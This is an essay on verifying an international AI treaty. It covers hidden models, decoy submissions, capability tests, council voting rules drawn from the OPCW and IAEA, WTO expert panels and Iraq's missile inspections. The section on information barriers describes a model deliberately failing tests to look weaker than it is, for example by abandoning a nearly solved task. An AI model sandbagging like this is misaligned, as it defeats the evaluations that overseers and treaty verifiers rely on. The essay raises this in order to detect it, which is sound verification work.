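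Such a site could be small. Sixteen H100s have enough memory for the 400-billion-parameter model, although re-running its training would take far more chips. Human testers at the site could change prompts and tools as they went, with less negotiation than a fixed program requires.

Harack and colleagues include a mutually verified data centre in one of their plans for regulating AI development. They think states could not verify such regulation today but could after about five years of serious effort. Some of the equipment is now in trials. amodo's *AI Verification is needed for the US & China to pace AI development* describes the company's own pilot system, a rack of Nvidia H200s with devices that record network traffic so that a verifier can recompute parts of the work. amodo is a hardware company in this business, so it has a commercial reason to be optimistic. It also reports that another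 firm, Lucid Computing, is running a testbed in which a government-funded team attacks verification equipment and publishes the results, including the failures.

B still has to trust that nobody bribes a guard at the neutral site, but it takes that risk in its own data centres too. A has the larger problem, because B supplies the model file and could bring the wrong one. Scher and Thiergart acknowledge that it may be difficult to confirm that the right model is at the site, so a neutral site needs to be combined with a fingerprint or a training record.

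### Information barriers for warheads

Nuclear inspectors have faced the same two problems. A state that promises to dismantle a warhead has to show that the container it presents holds one, but a detailed measurement of the radiation would give away the design. The usual solution is an information barrier, a shielded set of electronics between the radiation detector and the inspector. It analyses the measurement and displays only a green or a red light.

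A device can check whether an object is a nuclear warhead by looking for agreed attributes, such as weapons-grade plutonium above a minimum mass, or by comparing the object with a template, a stored measurement of a warhead that both sides accept as genuine. The United States, Russia and the International Atomic Energy Agency worked on such devices from 1996 to 2002, and Britain and Norway later built a prototype. No treaty has used one to confirm a warhead.

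The inspector has to trust that the box doesn't always show green, and the host has to trust that it doesn't store the measurement. The two sides can design the box together, build several copies, and choose at random which to use and which to take apart. Baker and colleagues recommend similar random tear-downs for devices that monitor AI chips.

In AI, a capability score corresponds to an attribute and a fingerprint to a template. A state that wants credit for dismantling a warhead might present a dummy, which would have to imitate the radiation of plutonium. B instead wants a strong model to look weak, which only requires the model to fail. A barrier that displays only the score would also hide signs of deliberate failure, such as a model abandoning a task it has nearly solved, so the testers would need to search for those signs inside the barrier.

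*Nuclear Arms Control Verification* (2023) concludes that AI verification could become no harder than the nuclear verification that states have managed, if they first develop affordable methods that protect secrets and set up at least a partial system that they can extend quickly.

### The November 2026 paper and the draft agreement

On 24 November 2026, five days after Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen, the Safe AI Forum published *US-China Verification of Frontier AI* (Shih, Song and colleagues, 2026), a paper by twelve Chinese and Western researchers. The paper examines how to turn broad goals into concrete, checkable claims. It distinguishes oversight-based, proof-based and infrastructure-based verification, and treats them as complementary.

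For B's model, oversight would include inspectors who watch the test and question the engineers. Proofs would include the fingerprint, the re-run training record and the zero-knowledge methods. Infrastructure would include sealed chips, monitoring devices and the neutral data centre. These three approaches cover each other's gaps to some extent. An inspector may notice a second set of servers that no proof covers, while a fingerprint would reveal switched files that the inspector missed.

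Shih and colleagues say that some of the mechanisms are more mature than others, and that they need further research and testing with governments and industry. They also discuss how the two countries could do this research in a way both trust, which matters because B would have little reason to accept a sealed computer that A had developed alone. *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* (2025) also describes verification as well suited to joint work between rivals.

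The draft agreement by Scher and colleagues relies mainly on oversight. Officials from its technical body run the tests in the body's own facilities or in data centres it monitors. Member governments may learn which tests the officials used and receive a summary of the results, but they can't access a model they didn't train unless its owner agrees. B would still have to trust the officials, but these limits protect it much better than the draft's rule on documents, under which the United States and China see everything the technical body receives.

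But the testing rule applies to models from declared training and is meant to help decide whether the thresholds need revision. It leaves the methods to the technical body. To cover a dispute over an undeclared model, the drafters would have to extend the rule and add a way to verify that B has submitted the right model.

### An undeclared model has no fingerprint

Nobody deposited a fingerprint of the model when B's company trained it in secret. If B now offers a model for testing, a fingerprint taken today only prevents B from switching the files later, and can't show that this is the model the company trained last spring.

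B may even supply a genuine training record for the decoy. A large company trains many models, and one of the smaller ones could pass every re-run. A can still compare the decoy's compute with its estimate for the site, as it did with B's written answer. A decoy trained with 1.4 × 10^26 FLOP would leave more than half of the estimated 3.1 × 10^26 unexplained. If B instead offers a model that accounts for all of it, that model is over the 3 × 10^26 limit and therefore covered.

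B could say that it used the remaining chip time to serve customers, and verifiers could then re-run samples of that work too. A's estimate is the weak point, since it might be wrong by a factor of 1.6 in either direction. A decoy trained with 2.5 × 10^26 FLOP would fall well within that error and below the limit. This kind of accounting also misses training on chips that A doesn't know about, and it is less useful for a capability threshold, since two models trained with equal compute may differ greatly in ability.

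A may also learn something from how B uses the model. Scher and Thiergart suggest using intelligence services to find out whether a state is running a far more capable model than the one it showed. They expect wide economic use to be fairly visible, and use for hacking or AI research to be much less visible. If an insider supplied some of the secret model's answers, A could compare them with answers from the model B showed, as auditors do with commercial servers, though further training by B could make the comparison less clear.

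The treaty could make the problem rarer by requiring every large data centre to deposit a commitment each week for every training run, including runs well below the threshold, since a commitment reveals nothing about the weights. An agreement that required advance declaration of large runs, which War on the Rocks uses as its reference case, would be a natural starting point for these deposits. A company with a secret project wouldn't make them, but if its site had run at high load for 90 days, there would be no deposits to match. An honest company would have a dated record to use in its defence.

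### What a negative test is worth

Suppose the testers find that B's model is below the threshold. How far this should reassure A depends on how often the test would catch a covered model. Let p be the chance, before the test, that B's secret model is covered, d the chance that the test catches it if so, and f the false-alarm rate. After a negative result, the chance that the model is covered is

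p(1 − d) / [p(1 − d) + (1 − p)(1 − f)]

If p is 30%, then 300 of 1,000 disputes of this kind would involve a covered model and 700 would not. If f is 5%, a test that catches 60% of covered models would miss 120 of the 300 and correctly clear 665 of the 700. Of the 785 negative results, 120 would be wrong, so after a negative result A should still put the chance that the model is covered at about 15%. If proof of identity and good access raise the catch rate to 90%, the test would miss only 30 covered models and that chance would fall to about 4%.

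The catch rate is roughly the chance that the testers have the right model multiplied by the chance that they bring out its ability. With assumed values for both, the improvements can be separated:

| | Right model | Ability found | Catch rate | Chance covered after a negative | Chance covered after a positive |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary test | 75% | 80% | 60% | 15% | 84% |
| Identity proved | 95% | 80% | 76% | 10% | 87% |
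| Better access | 75% | 95% | 71% | 11% | 86% |
| Both | 95% | 95% | 90% | 4% | 89% |

A positive result is almost equally strong evidence in every row, because a weak decoy seldom looks strong. Proving the model's identity therefore helps B most if B is innocent, because the proof makes a negative result convincing.

A 75% chance that B presents the right model is a generous assumption when the model is undeclared and has no fingerprint. If the chance were only one in five, even excellent testers would catch just 19% of covered models, and a negative result would lower A's estimate that the model is covered only from 30% to 27%. Negative results from two independent tests that each catch 60% of covered models would lower that estimate to about 7%, but if B gives both teams the same decoy, the second result adds almost no information.

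## Referral to an executive council

If neither B's letters nor a second test has settled whether the treaty covers the model, A can take the dispute to the treaty's executive council. The council can rule that B broke the treaty, which no laboratory can do. But the council is made up of governments, so its ruling depends on which ones are members and how many votes the treaty requires, as well as on the evidence.

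### What the council decides

The Chemical Weapons Convention is most detailed about the council's work after an inspection. The OPCW's director-general sends the inspectors' report to A, B, the council and every other member state. A and B submit their own assessments, other states may add their views, and the director-general circulates these too. The council then considers whether anyone has broken the convention, whether A's request fell within its scope, and whether A abused its right to ask. A and B may take part in the review.

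If the council finds a breach, it decides how B must correct it and may recommend further measures to the conference of all member states. If it finds that A abused the procedure, it considers whether A should pay part of the cost. If A instead asks for a special session because B's clarification did not satisfy A, the states involved may take part even if they have no seat on the council.

The secretariat is supposed to supply the facts. Trapp cites the legal scholar Thilo Marauhn, who calls fact-finding the first and decisive step in judging compliance. In Marauhn's view, the director-general must ensure that the findings are relevant to the accusation, but need not decide the case in advance.

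The convention is vague about who makes the final decision on whether a state has complied. Some negotiators wanted each government to judge for itself, while others expected the council to decide. Trapp infers that the council has this power because the voting rules let it decide by majority when its members disagree. In practice, governments still form their own opinions, and A may keep treating B as a cheat after the council has cleared B.

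To keep fact-finding separate from interpreting the treaty, somebody has to turn the accusation into questions that inspectors can answer. If a company exceeds the limit of 10^24 FLOP only when post-training counts, the secretariat should report pre-training and post-training compute separately. If it reported only the total, it would be deciding that post-training counts, which is the council's decision. The report should still give figures, because diplomats told only that the company had done "substantial" training would have to estimate the compute themselves.

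The draft by Scher and colleagues separates fact-finding from settlement less clearly than the Chemical Weapons Convention does. Its council may ask the technical body to recommend how to resolve a dispute, whereas the expert group in the Convention's clarification procedure submits only a factual report. Two governments that want to settle might welcome a proposal from engineers, but a government that dislikes the proposal has a reason to attack the engineers' measurements.

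### From consensus to voting

For its first 15 years the chemical weapons council decided almost everything by consensus. The convention's preparatory commission had left more than 60 issues open, and Trapp suggests that voting on them might have made it harder for Russia, Iran and Pakistan to join. But the council put off or avoided any decision it could not agree on. Trapp quotes another researcher's description of this as a "culture of deferral" and says it also weakened some of the convention's rules.

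The method worked well when two powerful members were openly going to break a rule. The convention required every state to destroy its chemical weapons by 29 April 2012, and the United States and Russia were not going to finish in time. After more than a year of negotiation, the members agreed that both must set a new completion date, report regularly on progress and accept visits from the council. The decision used the word "compliance" only twice, both in its preamble. The members could have amended the convention instead, but that would have made the delay legal.

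An AI council could handle some cases in the same way. If B admits that a company exceeded the limit by mistake, the council could place the model under monitoring without formally finding a breach. But the Americans and Russians had declared their stockpiles, and the members disagreed only about timing. If a government denies having a model at all, the council has nothing comparable to negotiate over.

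Syria joined the convention in 2013, after a sarin attack on the Damascus suburb of Ghouta and under threat of Western air strikes. The council, which was still united, instructed the secretariat to inspect any site that a member identified as part of the Syrian weapons programme, unless the director-general thought an inspection unwarranted or unless consultations had resolved the matter. The council gave itself no power to stop such an inspection. According to Trapp, no state had used this procedure by 2019. The director-general instead set up two teams with Syria's consent, one to investigate reported attacks and the other to examine gaps in Syria's declaration. The members had never negotiated terms of reference for either team, so critics could easily accuse the teams of bias or poor procedure.

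The council split when investigators began to name the attackers. A joint body of the United Nations and the OPCW blamed Syrian forces for several attacks, including one with sarin at the town of Khan Shaykhun. In November 2017 the council received two draft decisions about that attack. Russia and Iran proposed one that questioned the investigation, while Colombia, Estonia, Saudi Arabia and the United States proposed one that held the Syrian government responsible and set out what it must do. The council adopted neither, and Russia vetoed the joint body's renewal in the UN Security Council.

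The poisoning of Sergei Skripal in Salisbury deepened the division. In April 2018 Russia asked the council to support a joint British and Russian investigation and lost by 15 votes to six, with 17 members abstaining. British officials alluded to an undeclared Russian weapons programme, but Trapp notes that they never formally pursued it at the OPCW as a case of non-compliance.

That June, Britain and its allies took the question of attribution to the conference of all members, which voted 82 to 24 to have the secretariat investigate who was responsible for chemical attacks in Syria. Some states objected that this amounted to amending the convention. The council and the conference still had the formal power to decide what a report meant. But they have very little left to determine if investigators find that a government's air force dropped sarin, since the convention bans its use.

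In April 2020 the new investigators attributed three attacks in March 2017 to the Syrian air force. In July the council voted 29 to 3, with nine abstentions, to give Syria 90 days to declare the facilities involved and any weapons it still had. China, Iran and Russia voted against. Syria did not comply, and in April 2021, four years after the attacks, the conference suspended its voting rights by 87 votes to 15, with 34 abstentions. If an AI council took four years, B's model would be obsolete before the ruling, and B would already have had full use of it.

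### How many votes it takes

The conference elects the chemical weapons council's 41 members from regional groups for two-year terms. According to the OPCW's *Executive Council*, the council still generally seeks consensus, but it can decide matters of substance by a two-thirds majority and matters of procedure by a simple majority. Both majorities are of the whole membership, so a decision on substance needs 28 votes.

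An abstention therefore has the same effect as a vote against, and any 14 members can block a decision without voting against it. The 2020 decision on Syria passed with one more vote than it needed. If two of its supporters had abstained, it would have failed even though only three states voted against it.

Unlike the council, the conference of the Chemical Weapons Convention decides by two thirds of the members present and voting if it has not reached consensus after 24 hours. The 82 states that supported the 2018 decision were 77% of those that voted for or against, but only 54% of the 152 that attended, so the same support would have fallen well short under the council's rule.

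Under the convention, however, A does not need the council's approval for an inspection, which goes ahead unless the council votes to stop it within 12 hours. To stop it, three quarters of all members, or 31, must vote that the request is frivolous, abusive or clearly outside the convention's scope. Neither A nor B may take part in this vote. If both have seats, 39 members remain, and the inspection goes ahead if at least nine of them do not vote to stop it.

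Under the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty of 1996, which is not yet in force, at least 30 of the council's 51 members must approve an inspection within 96 hours. The negotiators' text had required a simple majority of 26, but China got the number raised. A member that doesn't take sides therefore helps the suspecting state under the chemical weapons rule and the suspected state under the test-ban rule. In a dispute between the United States and China, many governments would probably prefer not to take sides.

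The draft AI agreement requires consensus in the council for every decision to act, including approving an inspection and finding a breach. MIRI's *Summary* (2026), the institute's short guide to the draft, says that the council may never have any members besides the United States and China. The articles on the council, inspections and disputes contain no rule that stops a member from helping to decide its own case. If the accused state is China or the United States, it can therefore block both the inspection and a finding of breach.

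The same summary describes the council as a possible "neutral arbitrator". It could be neutral in a dispute between Japan and India, for example, if the United States and China agreed about the dispute, but not in one between the United States and China. Other governments could attend only if the council invited them, and they could speak but not vote.

Consensus has a long history in international bodies. Forethought's *An overview of some international organisations, with their voting structures* notes that the early ones required unanimity because governments thought nobody could impose a decision on a state against its will. Scher and colleagues give the similar practical reason that no AI agreement can work without both the United States and China. A council that could outvote either might never form.

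An earlier version of the text did allow the council to outvote them. *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, on the website of the 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, has a council of 15. The five permanent members of the UN Security Council have seats but no veto, and a conference of all parties elects the other ten for two-year terms. Each member has one vote, and a majority can approve an inspection or find a breach. This version also lets a suspected member vote on its own case, but it would need the support of several others to block a decision.

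The earlier text doesn't specify whether the required majority is of all members or of those present. A quorum is two thirds of the council, or ten members, so six votes could be enough if only those present are counted. A majority of all members always requires eight. If six members voted to inspect an American or Chinese laboratory, the government concerned would argue that the treaty required eight. The drafters could prevent this dispute by adding three or four words to specify which majority they mean.

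If A and B are the council's only members, a rule that excludes both from the vote leaves nobody to vote. Older treaties between two powers avoided this problem by letting each side inspect under agreed procedures and judge the other's compliance for itself. Scher and colleagues cite examples of these, the INF Treaty and the START treaties on long-range nuclear weapons, as precedents for the institutions they propose.

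The two-member council could use a version of this for inspections by letting each request go ahead unless both members agree to stop it. The draft already limits inspections to 20 a year in any one country, which would restrain a government that made requests only to harass its rival. This change would get inspectors into B's data centre, but the council still could not find B in breach without B's agreement.

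### Syria and Iran at the nuclear agency

Scher and colleagues say their council emulates the Board of Governors, the 35-member body that oversees the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA). Unlike the council, the board gives no member a veto. It decides most questions by a simple majority of those voting, not counting abstentions.

In September 2007 Israel bombed a building near Dair Alzour in eastern Syria. Syria said it was a military site with no nuclear purpose, cleared the wreckage and put up a new building. It let IAEA inspectors visit once, in June 2008, and they found uranium particles that did not match Syria's declared material. Syria then refused further access to the site. In May 2011 the agency's director-general, Yukiya Amano, reported that the destroyed building was "very likely" a nuclear reactor that Syria should have declared.

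On 9 June 2011 the board found Syria in non-compliance by 17 votes to six, with 11 abstentions and one member absent. Russia and China voted against. The secretariat had stated a probability, and the board decided that it was high enough to find a breach. An AI council would have to make the same kind of decision if B wiped the servers before the inspectors arrived.

The board also reported Syria to the UN Security Council, where Russia and China opposed any action and none followed. Syria gave the inspectors no further help with the site for more than a decade. The Assad government fell in December 2024, and the new government then promised to cooperate.

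On 31 May 2025 Amano's successor, Rafael Grossi, reported that Iran had used undeclared nuclear material at three sites in a secret programme that lasted until the early 2000s, and that it had not given credible answers about the sites. On 12 June the board found Iran in non-compliance for the first time since 2005. Nineteen members voted in favour, Russia, China and Burkina Faso voted against, 11 abstained and two did not vote. Iran responded by announcing a new enrichment plant.

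Israel attacked Iran the next day, and the United States bombed three nuclear sites on 22 June. Israel had been planning its campaign for months, so the vote didn't cause the war, but Iranian officials accused the agency of helping to make it possible. In early July Iran suspended cooperation with the IAEA, and inspectors could no longer track Iran's stock of highly enriched uranium.

A finding of breach may make an attack more likely, because it gives the attacker a better public argument. Scher and colleagues want fast rulings to hold off the use of force, but those rulings could therefore encourage it. If B expects that, it has a strong reason to keep inspectors out and to collect votes on the council.

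### Three votes under six rules

The table applies each voting rule to the 2020 vote on Syria at the OPCW and to the two votes at the IAEA. It scales the test-ban rule to the size of each council, so 30 of 51 becomes 25 of 41 or 21 of 35. The last row covers the case where A has requested an inspection and every member that did not support the original decision now tries to stop the inspection.

| Rule | OPCW on Syria, 2020 (29 for, 3 against, 9 abstaining) | IAEA on Syria, 2011 (17 for, 6 against, 11 abstaining) | IAEA on Iran, 2025 (19 for, 3 against, 11 abstaining) |
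|---|---|---|---|
| More votes for than against (IAEA board) | Passes | Passes | Passes |
| Majority of all members | Passes, 21 needed | Fails, 18 needed | Passes, 18 needed |
| 30 of every 51 members (test ban) | Passes, 25 needed | Fails, 21 needed | Fails, 21 needed |
| Two thirds of all members (OPCW council) | Passes, 28 needed | Fails, 24 needed | Fails, 24 needed |
| Consensus (draft AI agreement) | Fails | Fails | Fails |
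| Inspection unless three quarters object (OPCW council) | Goes ahead, 31 needed to stop it | Goes ahead, 27 needed to stop it | Goes ahead, 27 needed to stop it |

With the same evidence and votes, both of the nuclear agency's findings would have failed under the chemical weapons rule. The finding against Syria would have failed by one vote even under a rule requiring a majority of all members. But governments decide how to vote partly based on the voting rule, so some abstainers might have voted differently if an abstention had counted as a no. This could make a finding easier or harder to pass. For example, a state that knows its abstention will defeat a motion may come under more pressure to support it.

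None of the three decisions in the table had consensus. Even a council of only the United States and China would have deadlocked each time, because the United States voted for all three decisions and China voted against them. None of the cases concerned an American or Chinese programme.

The last row shows how strongly the chemical weapons rule favours inspections. Even with all the abstainers on their side, opponents would have had only 12 of the 31 votes needed to block one at the OPCW, and 17 or 14 of 27 at the IAEA. An AI treaty could use this rule for inspections and the two-thirds rule for findings. A would then need few supporters to get inspectors into a data centre, but many more to have B declared in breach. This seems right, because a mistaken inspection would mean some lost secrecy and a few days of disruption for B, while a mistaken finding could bring sanctions or worse.

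### Alliances

Critics of councils say governments vote with their allies. Trapp, who is sympathetic to the OPCW, concludes that after the attacks in Syria and Salisbury its members increasingly decided according to political allegiance. The conference's votes in 2018 support his conclusion. The June decision passed by 82 to 24. In November, the members voted 82 to 30 to reject a Chinese and Russian proposal on the same subject, and 99 to 27 to approve a budget that funded the new investigators. Alliances also affect who gets a seat. Russia had been on the council for 25 years when the conference declined to re-elect it in November 2023.

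Western governments also protect their friends. In 2004 South Korea, an American ally, admitted that its scientists had secretly enriched a small amount of uranium and separated a little plutonium. The IAEA board expressed serious concern but did not find South Korea in non-compliance or report it to the Security Council. The next year the board found Iran in non-compliance. Both states had failed to declare nuclear work that their agreements with the agency required them to declare, although Iran's programme was far larger and Iran had concealed much more.

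An AI council would have more room for this kind of favouritism, because its evidence would often be less clear than a chemical analysis. If the margin of error on a compute estimate or capability score includes the treaty's limit, the result is consistent with either verdict. Members could then vote with their allies and cite the technical report without misrepresenting it. A treaty can reduce this problem by specifying in advance how the council must treat such results.

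Loyalty to allies doesn't explain all the votes, though. Western states have ten of the chemical weapons council's 41 seats, so at least 19 of the 29 votes against Syria in 2020 came from other regions. Some of those governments may have yielded to pressure, but the investigators' report gave them a reason they could defend in public. Great powers sometimes change sides as well. In February 2006 Russia and China voted with the United States to report Iran to the Security Council, and the IAEA board passed the resolution by 27 votes to three.

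The aftermath of that vote is the best argument for leaving the decision to states. In December 2006 the Security Council unanimously imposed sanctions on Iran, which Russia or China could have vetoed. The same board's 2011 finding against Syria had no such support, so it changed nothing. A panel of scientists might have reached a better-reasoned verdict in either case, but it could not have frozen bank accounts or stopped cargo ships. Trapp makes the related point that in international law states write the rules, bring the accusations, judge them and enforce the result, and are sometimes the offenders too.

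Some of the states that matter most for enforcing an AI treaty are fairly small. According to MIRI's summary, one Taiwanese company, TSMC, makes most AI chips, using machines that only the Dutch company ASML produces. A finding that the Netherlands helped reach would probably have more effect on B's next data centre than one agreed by 20 governments with no part in the chip industry. This is a good reason to give such states seats, which the two-member council would not do. Taiwan is a harder case because China would not accept it as a member. Scher and colleagues suggest that Taiwan could follow the agreement without joining it, as it already does with nuclear inspections.

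Forethought's overview lists ways to give more important states more influence without giving any of them a veto, including weighted votes, permanent seats and "concurrent majorities", which require a decision to win a majority in each of several groups of states. An AI treaty might require a majority among the states with large AI or chip industries and another among the rest. The United States could not then win a ruling against China with only the votes of small allies, and China could not block one with only its own vote. Weighting votes by the number of chips each state owns would be a poor choice because it would give the most votes to the states most likely to be accused.

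China and the United States might reject any council that could outvote them. However, both belong to the OPCW and the IAEA, where neither has a veto, and China has stayed in both after losing important votes. None of those votes concerned an accusation against China, and nobody knows how either government would react to a formal finding that one of its leading companies had trained an illegal model.

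B may well have the votes to prevent such a finding, so it also matters who sees the evidence. Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, every member state receives the inspectors' report, whatever the council later decides. The draft AI agreement guarantees a copy only to the United States and China. The earlier version required its agency to give all parties enough information to judge for themselves, but only when the agency had determined that a declared training run violated the treaty.

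The drafters could extend that rule to undeclared models. The report to all members could leave out the training log and anything else that would help a competitor, and give only the size of the run, its dates, the margin of error and how far B had cooperated. If B then blocked the vote, the Dutch government could still use the report to decide whether ASML should keep selling machines to B's chipmakers.

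## Panels of outside experts

If B can block the council's vote, A may do better to have part of the question decided outside the council. The number of operations used in a training run is a matter of fact, so a treaty can leave the estimate to specialists who take instructions from neither side. Older agreements differ in how they choose these specialists, and even more in whether governments have to accept their findings.

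### How a trade panel consults scientists

The World Trade Organization (WTO) has consulted scientists in disputes between governments for almost 30 years. When one member complains about another's trade rules, a panel of three people, usually trade lawyers or diplomats, hears the case. Panelists are rarely scientists, but they may have to decide whether a hormone in beef or a disease on an apple poses a risk.

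Article 13 of the Dispute Settlement Understanding, the WTO's rulebook for these cases, lets a panel seek technical advice from anyone it chooses. For a disputed scientific fact, it can request a written report from an expert review group, which works under the rules in Appendix 4:

1. The panel decides whether to set up a group, writes its terms of reference and picks its members. Neither government can insist on having one.
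2. The members need professional standing and experience in the field. Officials of the two governments can't serve, and their other citizens can serve only if both governments agree or the panel can't find the expertise elsewhere.
3. The group may ask anyone for information after telling the government concerned, and member states must answer promptly and fully.
4. Both governments see everything the group receives except confidential material. If the owner won't release that, it supplies a summary.
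5. The group sends both governments a draft, considers their comments and gives its final report to the panel.

The report is "advisory only", so the panel still decides what the facts are.

Two other WTO agreements add rules for particular subjects. Under the *Agreement on the Application of Sanitary and Phytosanitary Measures* (1994), which covers food safety and animal and plant health, a panel should seek expert advice whenever a dispute involves scientific or technical issues, and consult both governments when choosing the experts. The *Agreement on Technical Barriers to Trade*, which covers product standards, lets either government request a technical expert group, though the panel can refuse. Its rules for the group copy Appendix 4 almost word for word but leave out the sentence that makes the report advisory. The omission changes little in practice, because the group still reports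 to the panel.

By August 2022 no panel had set up an expert review group, according to the WTO's index of its case law. Panels consult individual scientists instead. They send written questions, each expert answers separately, the governments comment on the answers, and everyone then meets to discuss them. The panel in the first dispute over hormone-treated beef chose this method because it wanted to hear a range of opinions. The method also avoided the rule against citizens of the two sides serving on a review group, and the panel's experts included nationals of each side.

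The Appellate Body, which heard appeals against panel rulings, set some limits on the use of experts. In a dispute over Australian restrictions on apples, a panel asked its experts whether importing only mature apples without symptoms would give Australia the level of protection it wanted. The Appellate Body had reservations about the question because experts can estimate how much risk remains, but the panel itself must decide the legal question of whether that risk is low enough under the agreement. In an earlier case, brought by the United States against Japan, a panel used its experts' advice to rule against Japan on the basis of a testing method that the United States had never proposed. The Appellate Body reversed the finding because a panel may use experts to understand a complaint but not to make it for the complaining government.

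Governments also disagree about whether a case needs experts. When Mexico challenged Costa Rica's restrictions on avocados, Mexico called the dispute scientific and Costa Rica called it highly legal. The panel consulted experts because its members lacked the necessary expertise. If state A complains that a training run was too large, state B has the same reason as Costa Rica to call the whole dispute legal.

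### Beef hormones and modified crops

The European Union has banned imports of beef from cattle treated with growth hormones since 1989. The United States and Canada complained to the WTO. The first panel began in May 1996 and reported in August 1997. Most of its experts thought the hormones safe if farmers used them properly. One of them, George Lucier, estimated that about one in every million women would get breast cancer from eating meat from cattle treated with oestrogens. The Appellate Body gave this figure little weight because Lucier had not based it on studies of hormone residues in such meat. In January 1998 it ruled that the EU had no proper risk assessment to support the ban.

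The EU kept the ban, and from 1999 the United States and Canada imposed extra tariffs on European goods in retaliation. After commissioning more studies, the EU adopted a new version of the ban in 2003 and complained the next year that the retaliation should have ended. The panel in this second dispute worked from February 2005 to March 2008. Two of its experts, Jacques Boisseau and Alan Boobis, had taken part in the international assessments that found the hormones safe. The EU's new assessment disagreed with those, so the two scientists had to judge a criticism of work they had contributed to.

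The EU appealed, and in *United States* (2008) the WTO Appellate Body held that consulting the two men had compromised the panel's impartiality. Partly for this reason, it reversed the panel's findings against the new ban. It lacked the facts to decide whether the ban was legal, so the question was still open almost four years after the complaint. The governments settled in 2009 with a quota for hormone-free beef.

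The problem was that both men had already judged the same matter. The ruling did not question their competence or honesty, and it did not exclude everyone with a known opinion or a link to an international body.

The biotech case shows that experts may play only a small part even in a very long dispute. The United States, Canada and Argentina complained in 2003 that the EU had stopped approving genetically modified crops. The panel's work lasted from August 2003 to September 2006. It asked its experts whether European regulators had scientific reasons for demanding more information about particular crops, and whether the evidence justified bans by individual countries. It then ruled that the EU had delayed approvals too long and that the national bans lacked proper risk assessments. It did not decide the question most of the public cared about, whether the crops were safe.

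Under the WTO's rules, a panel should normally report within six months and should never take more than nine. Disputes involving a lot of science have taken far longer, and AI companies release new models every few months.

### Appeals that nobody can hear

WTO members must adopt a panel's ruling within 60 days of its publication unless one side appeals or every member agrees to reject it. Rejection would require the winner's agreement, so in practice the members can't vote a ruling down. If one side appeals, the members can't adopt the ruling until the appeal is over.

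Appeals to the WTO's Appellate Body should take 60 days, or 90 at most. Three judges have to hear each one, but the United States has blocked new appointments since 2017, complaining that the judges exceeded their powers and missed their deadlines. The Appellate Body fell below three members in December 2019. Its last member left in November 2020, and it still has none in 2026.

A government that loses before a World Trade Organization panel can appeal and stop the ruling from ever taking effect. In December 2022, panels ruled against American tariffs on steel and aluminium after complaints by China and others. The United States appealed the next month, and the rulings still have no legal force. More than 50 members, including China and the EU's member states, have agreed to send appeals to arbitrators, but the United States has not joined them.

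An AI treaty that allowed appeals would need a rule for appeals that nobody hears. If an appeal produces no decision by its deadline, the original finding should take effect, so that a government gains nothing by keeping the judges' seats empty.

### Iraq's Al Samoud 2 missile

In February 2003 United Nations inspectors asked outside experts whether an Iraqi missile exceeded a numerical limit, a question much closer to A's. After the 1991 Gulf War the Security Council had banned Iraq from having ballistic missiles with a range of more than 150 kilometres. Iraq later developed the Al Samoud 2, and in December 2002 it declared that the missile had exceeded the limit in some tests. *UN Finds No Long-Range Iraqi Missiles* (Hanely, 2003) reported that 13 of 40 test flights had done so. The longest reached 183 kilometres, 22% over the limit, according to the Washington Institute's *Iraq's al-Samoud*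 (2003).

The inspectors worked for UNMOVIC, a UN commission. UNMOVIC's *Examples of lessons learned* (2005) explains why its staff wanted outside help. A Scud missile with a range of 300 kilometres clearly breaks a 150-kilometre limit. Missiles with a range close to the limit are harder to judge, because the result of a test flight may depend on the conditions that day, and range also changes with the payload, the fuel load and how long the engine burns.

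Blix asked several governments to nominate missile specialists. According to UNMOVIC's *Twelfth quarterly report of the Executive Chairman* (2003), experts from China, France, Germany, Ukraine, Britain and the United States met in New York on 10 and 11 February. Russia's nominee could not attend. The inspectors briefed the experts on Iraq's missile programme and gave them the data Iraq had supplied, some of it only that day. Blix told the Iraqi government in *Text of Chief U.N. Inspector's Letter* that the experts also had four computer simulations of the missile's range. Specialists from four countries had run these separately, all using Iraq's figures.

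The panel concluded unanimously that both declared versions of the Al Samoud 2 could fly more than 150 kilometres. It reached no conclusion on a second missile, the Al Fatah, because it needed clearer data from Iraq. Iraq gave that missile's range as 144 kilometres, just under the 150-kilometre limit. The experts also found that some rebuilt casting chambers, which Iraq used to make solid-fuel motors, could produce motors for missiles with ranges far beyond the limit.

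Iraq objected that the missile would have a shorter range with a full warhead and guidance system. Aaron Karp, an American missile specialist, told Hanely, "They have a point". Victor Mizin, a Russian former inspector, thought the ban was mainly a political move to show that the UN was in control. RFE/RL (2003) reported that a Russian deputy foreign minister accepted that the range was too long but wanted further study before any final conclusion.

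The objection was reasonable as physics, but it failed because the UN's monitoring plan for Iraq covered any missile capable of flying more than 150 kilometres "regardless of payload". If the missile could exceed the limit with a light load, it was illegal, even if it fell short with a heavy one. The Security Council had approved this wording in 1991, long before anyone built the Al Samoud 2.

On 21 February 2003, Blix ordered Iraq to start destroying its Al-Samoud 2 missiles by 1 March, along with their engines, software and design documents. Iraq agreed "in principle" but called the decision unjustified, according to Reuters' *Latest on Iraqi letter agreeing to destroy Al-Samoud 2 missiles* (2003). Iraq started on time, and on 7 March Blix told the Security Council that it had destroyed 34 missiles, adding, "We are not watching the breaking of toothpicks" (*Oral introduction of the 12th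 quarterly report of UNMOVIC*, 2003). By 17 March it had destroyed 72 missiles and 47 warheads, according to the IAEA (2003).

The inspectors then left because the United States was about to invade, which it did on 20 March. UNMOVIC's *The development of Iraq's missile capabilities* (2003) records that the destruction was unfinished and that there had been no time to settle the question of the Al Fatah.

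Iraq probably complied mainly because an invasion force was gathering on its border. The experts still mattered. They came from China, France, Germany and the United States, whose governments disagreed bitterly about the war, so their unanimous finding was hard to call an American pretext. It also needed no vote to take effect, because the experts made the calculation and Blix issued the order under authority he already had from the Security Council.

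The panel took only two days because Iraq had handed over the data, and that data counted against Iraq. All four simulations used the same figures for the engine and the fuel, so comparing them could reveal an error in the calculation but not a false figure. Likewise, if B submits a false training log, four experts can separately apply the 6 × N × D rule to it and all get the same wrong answer.

An AI treaty could adapt the words "regardless of payload" by covering any model that can exceed the threshold with any prompts, tools or extra training costing less than a stated sum. B could then no longer argue that its customers never use the model the way the testers did.

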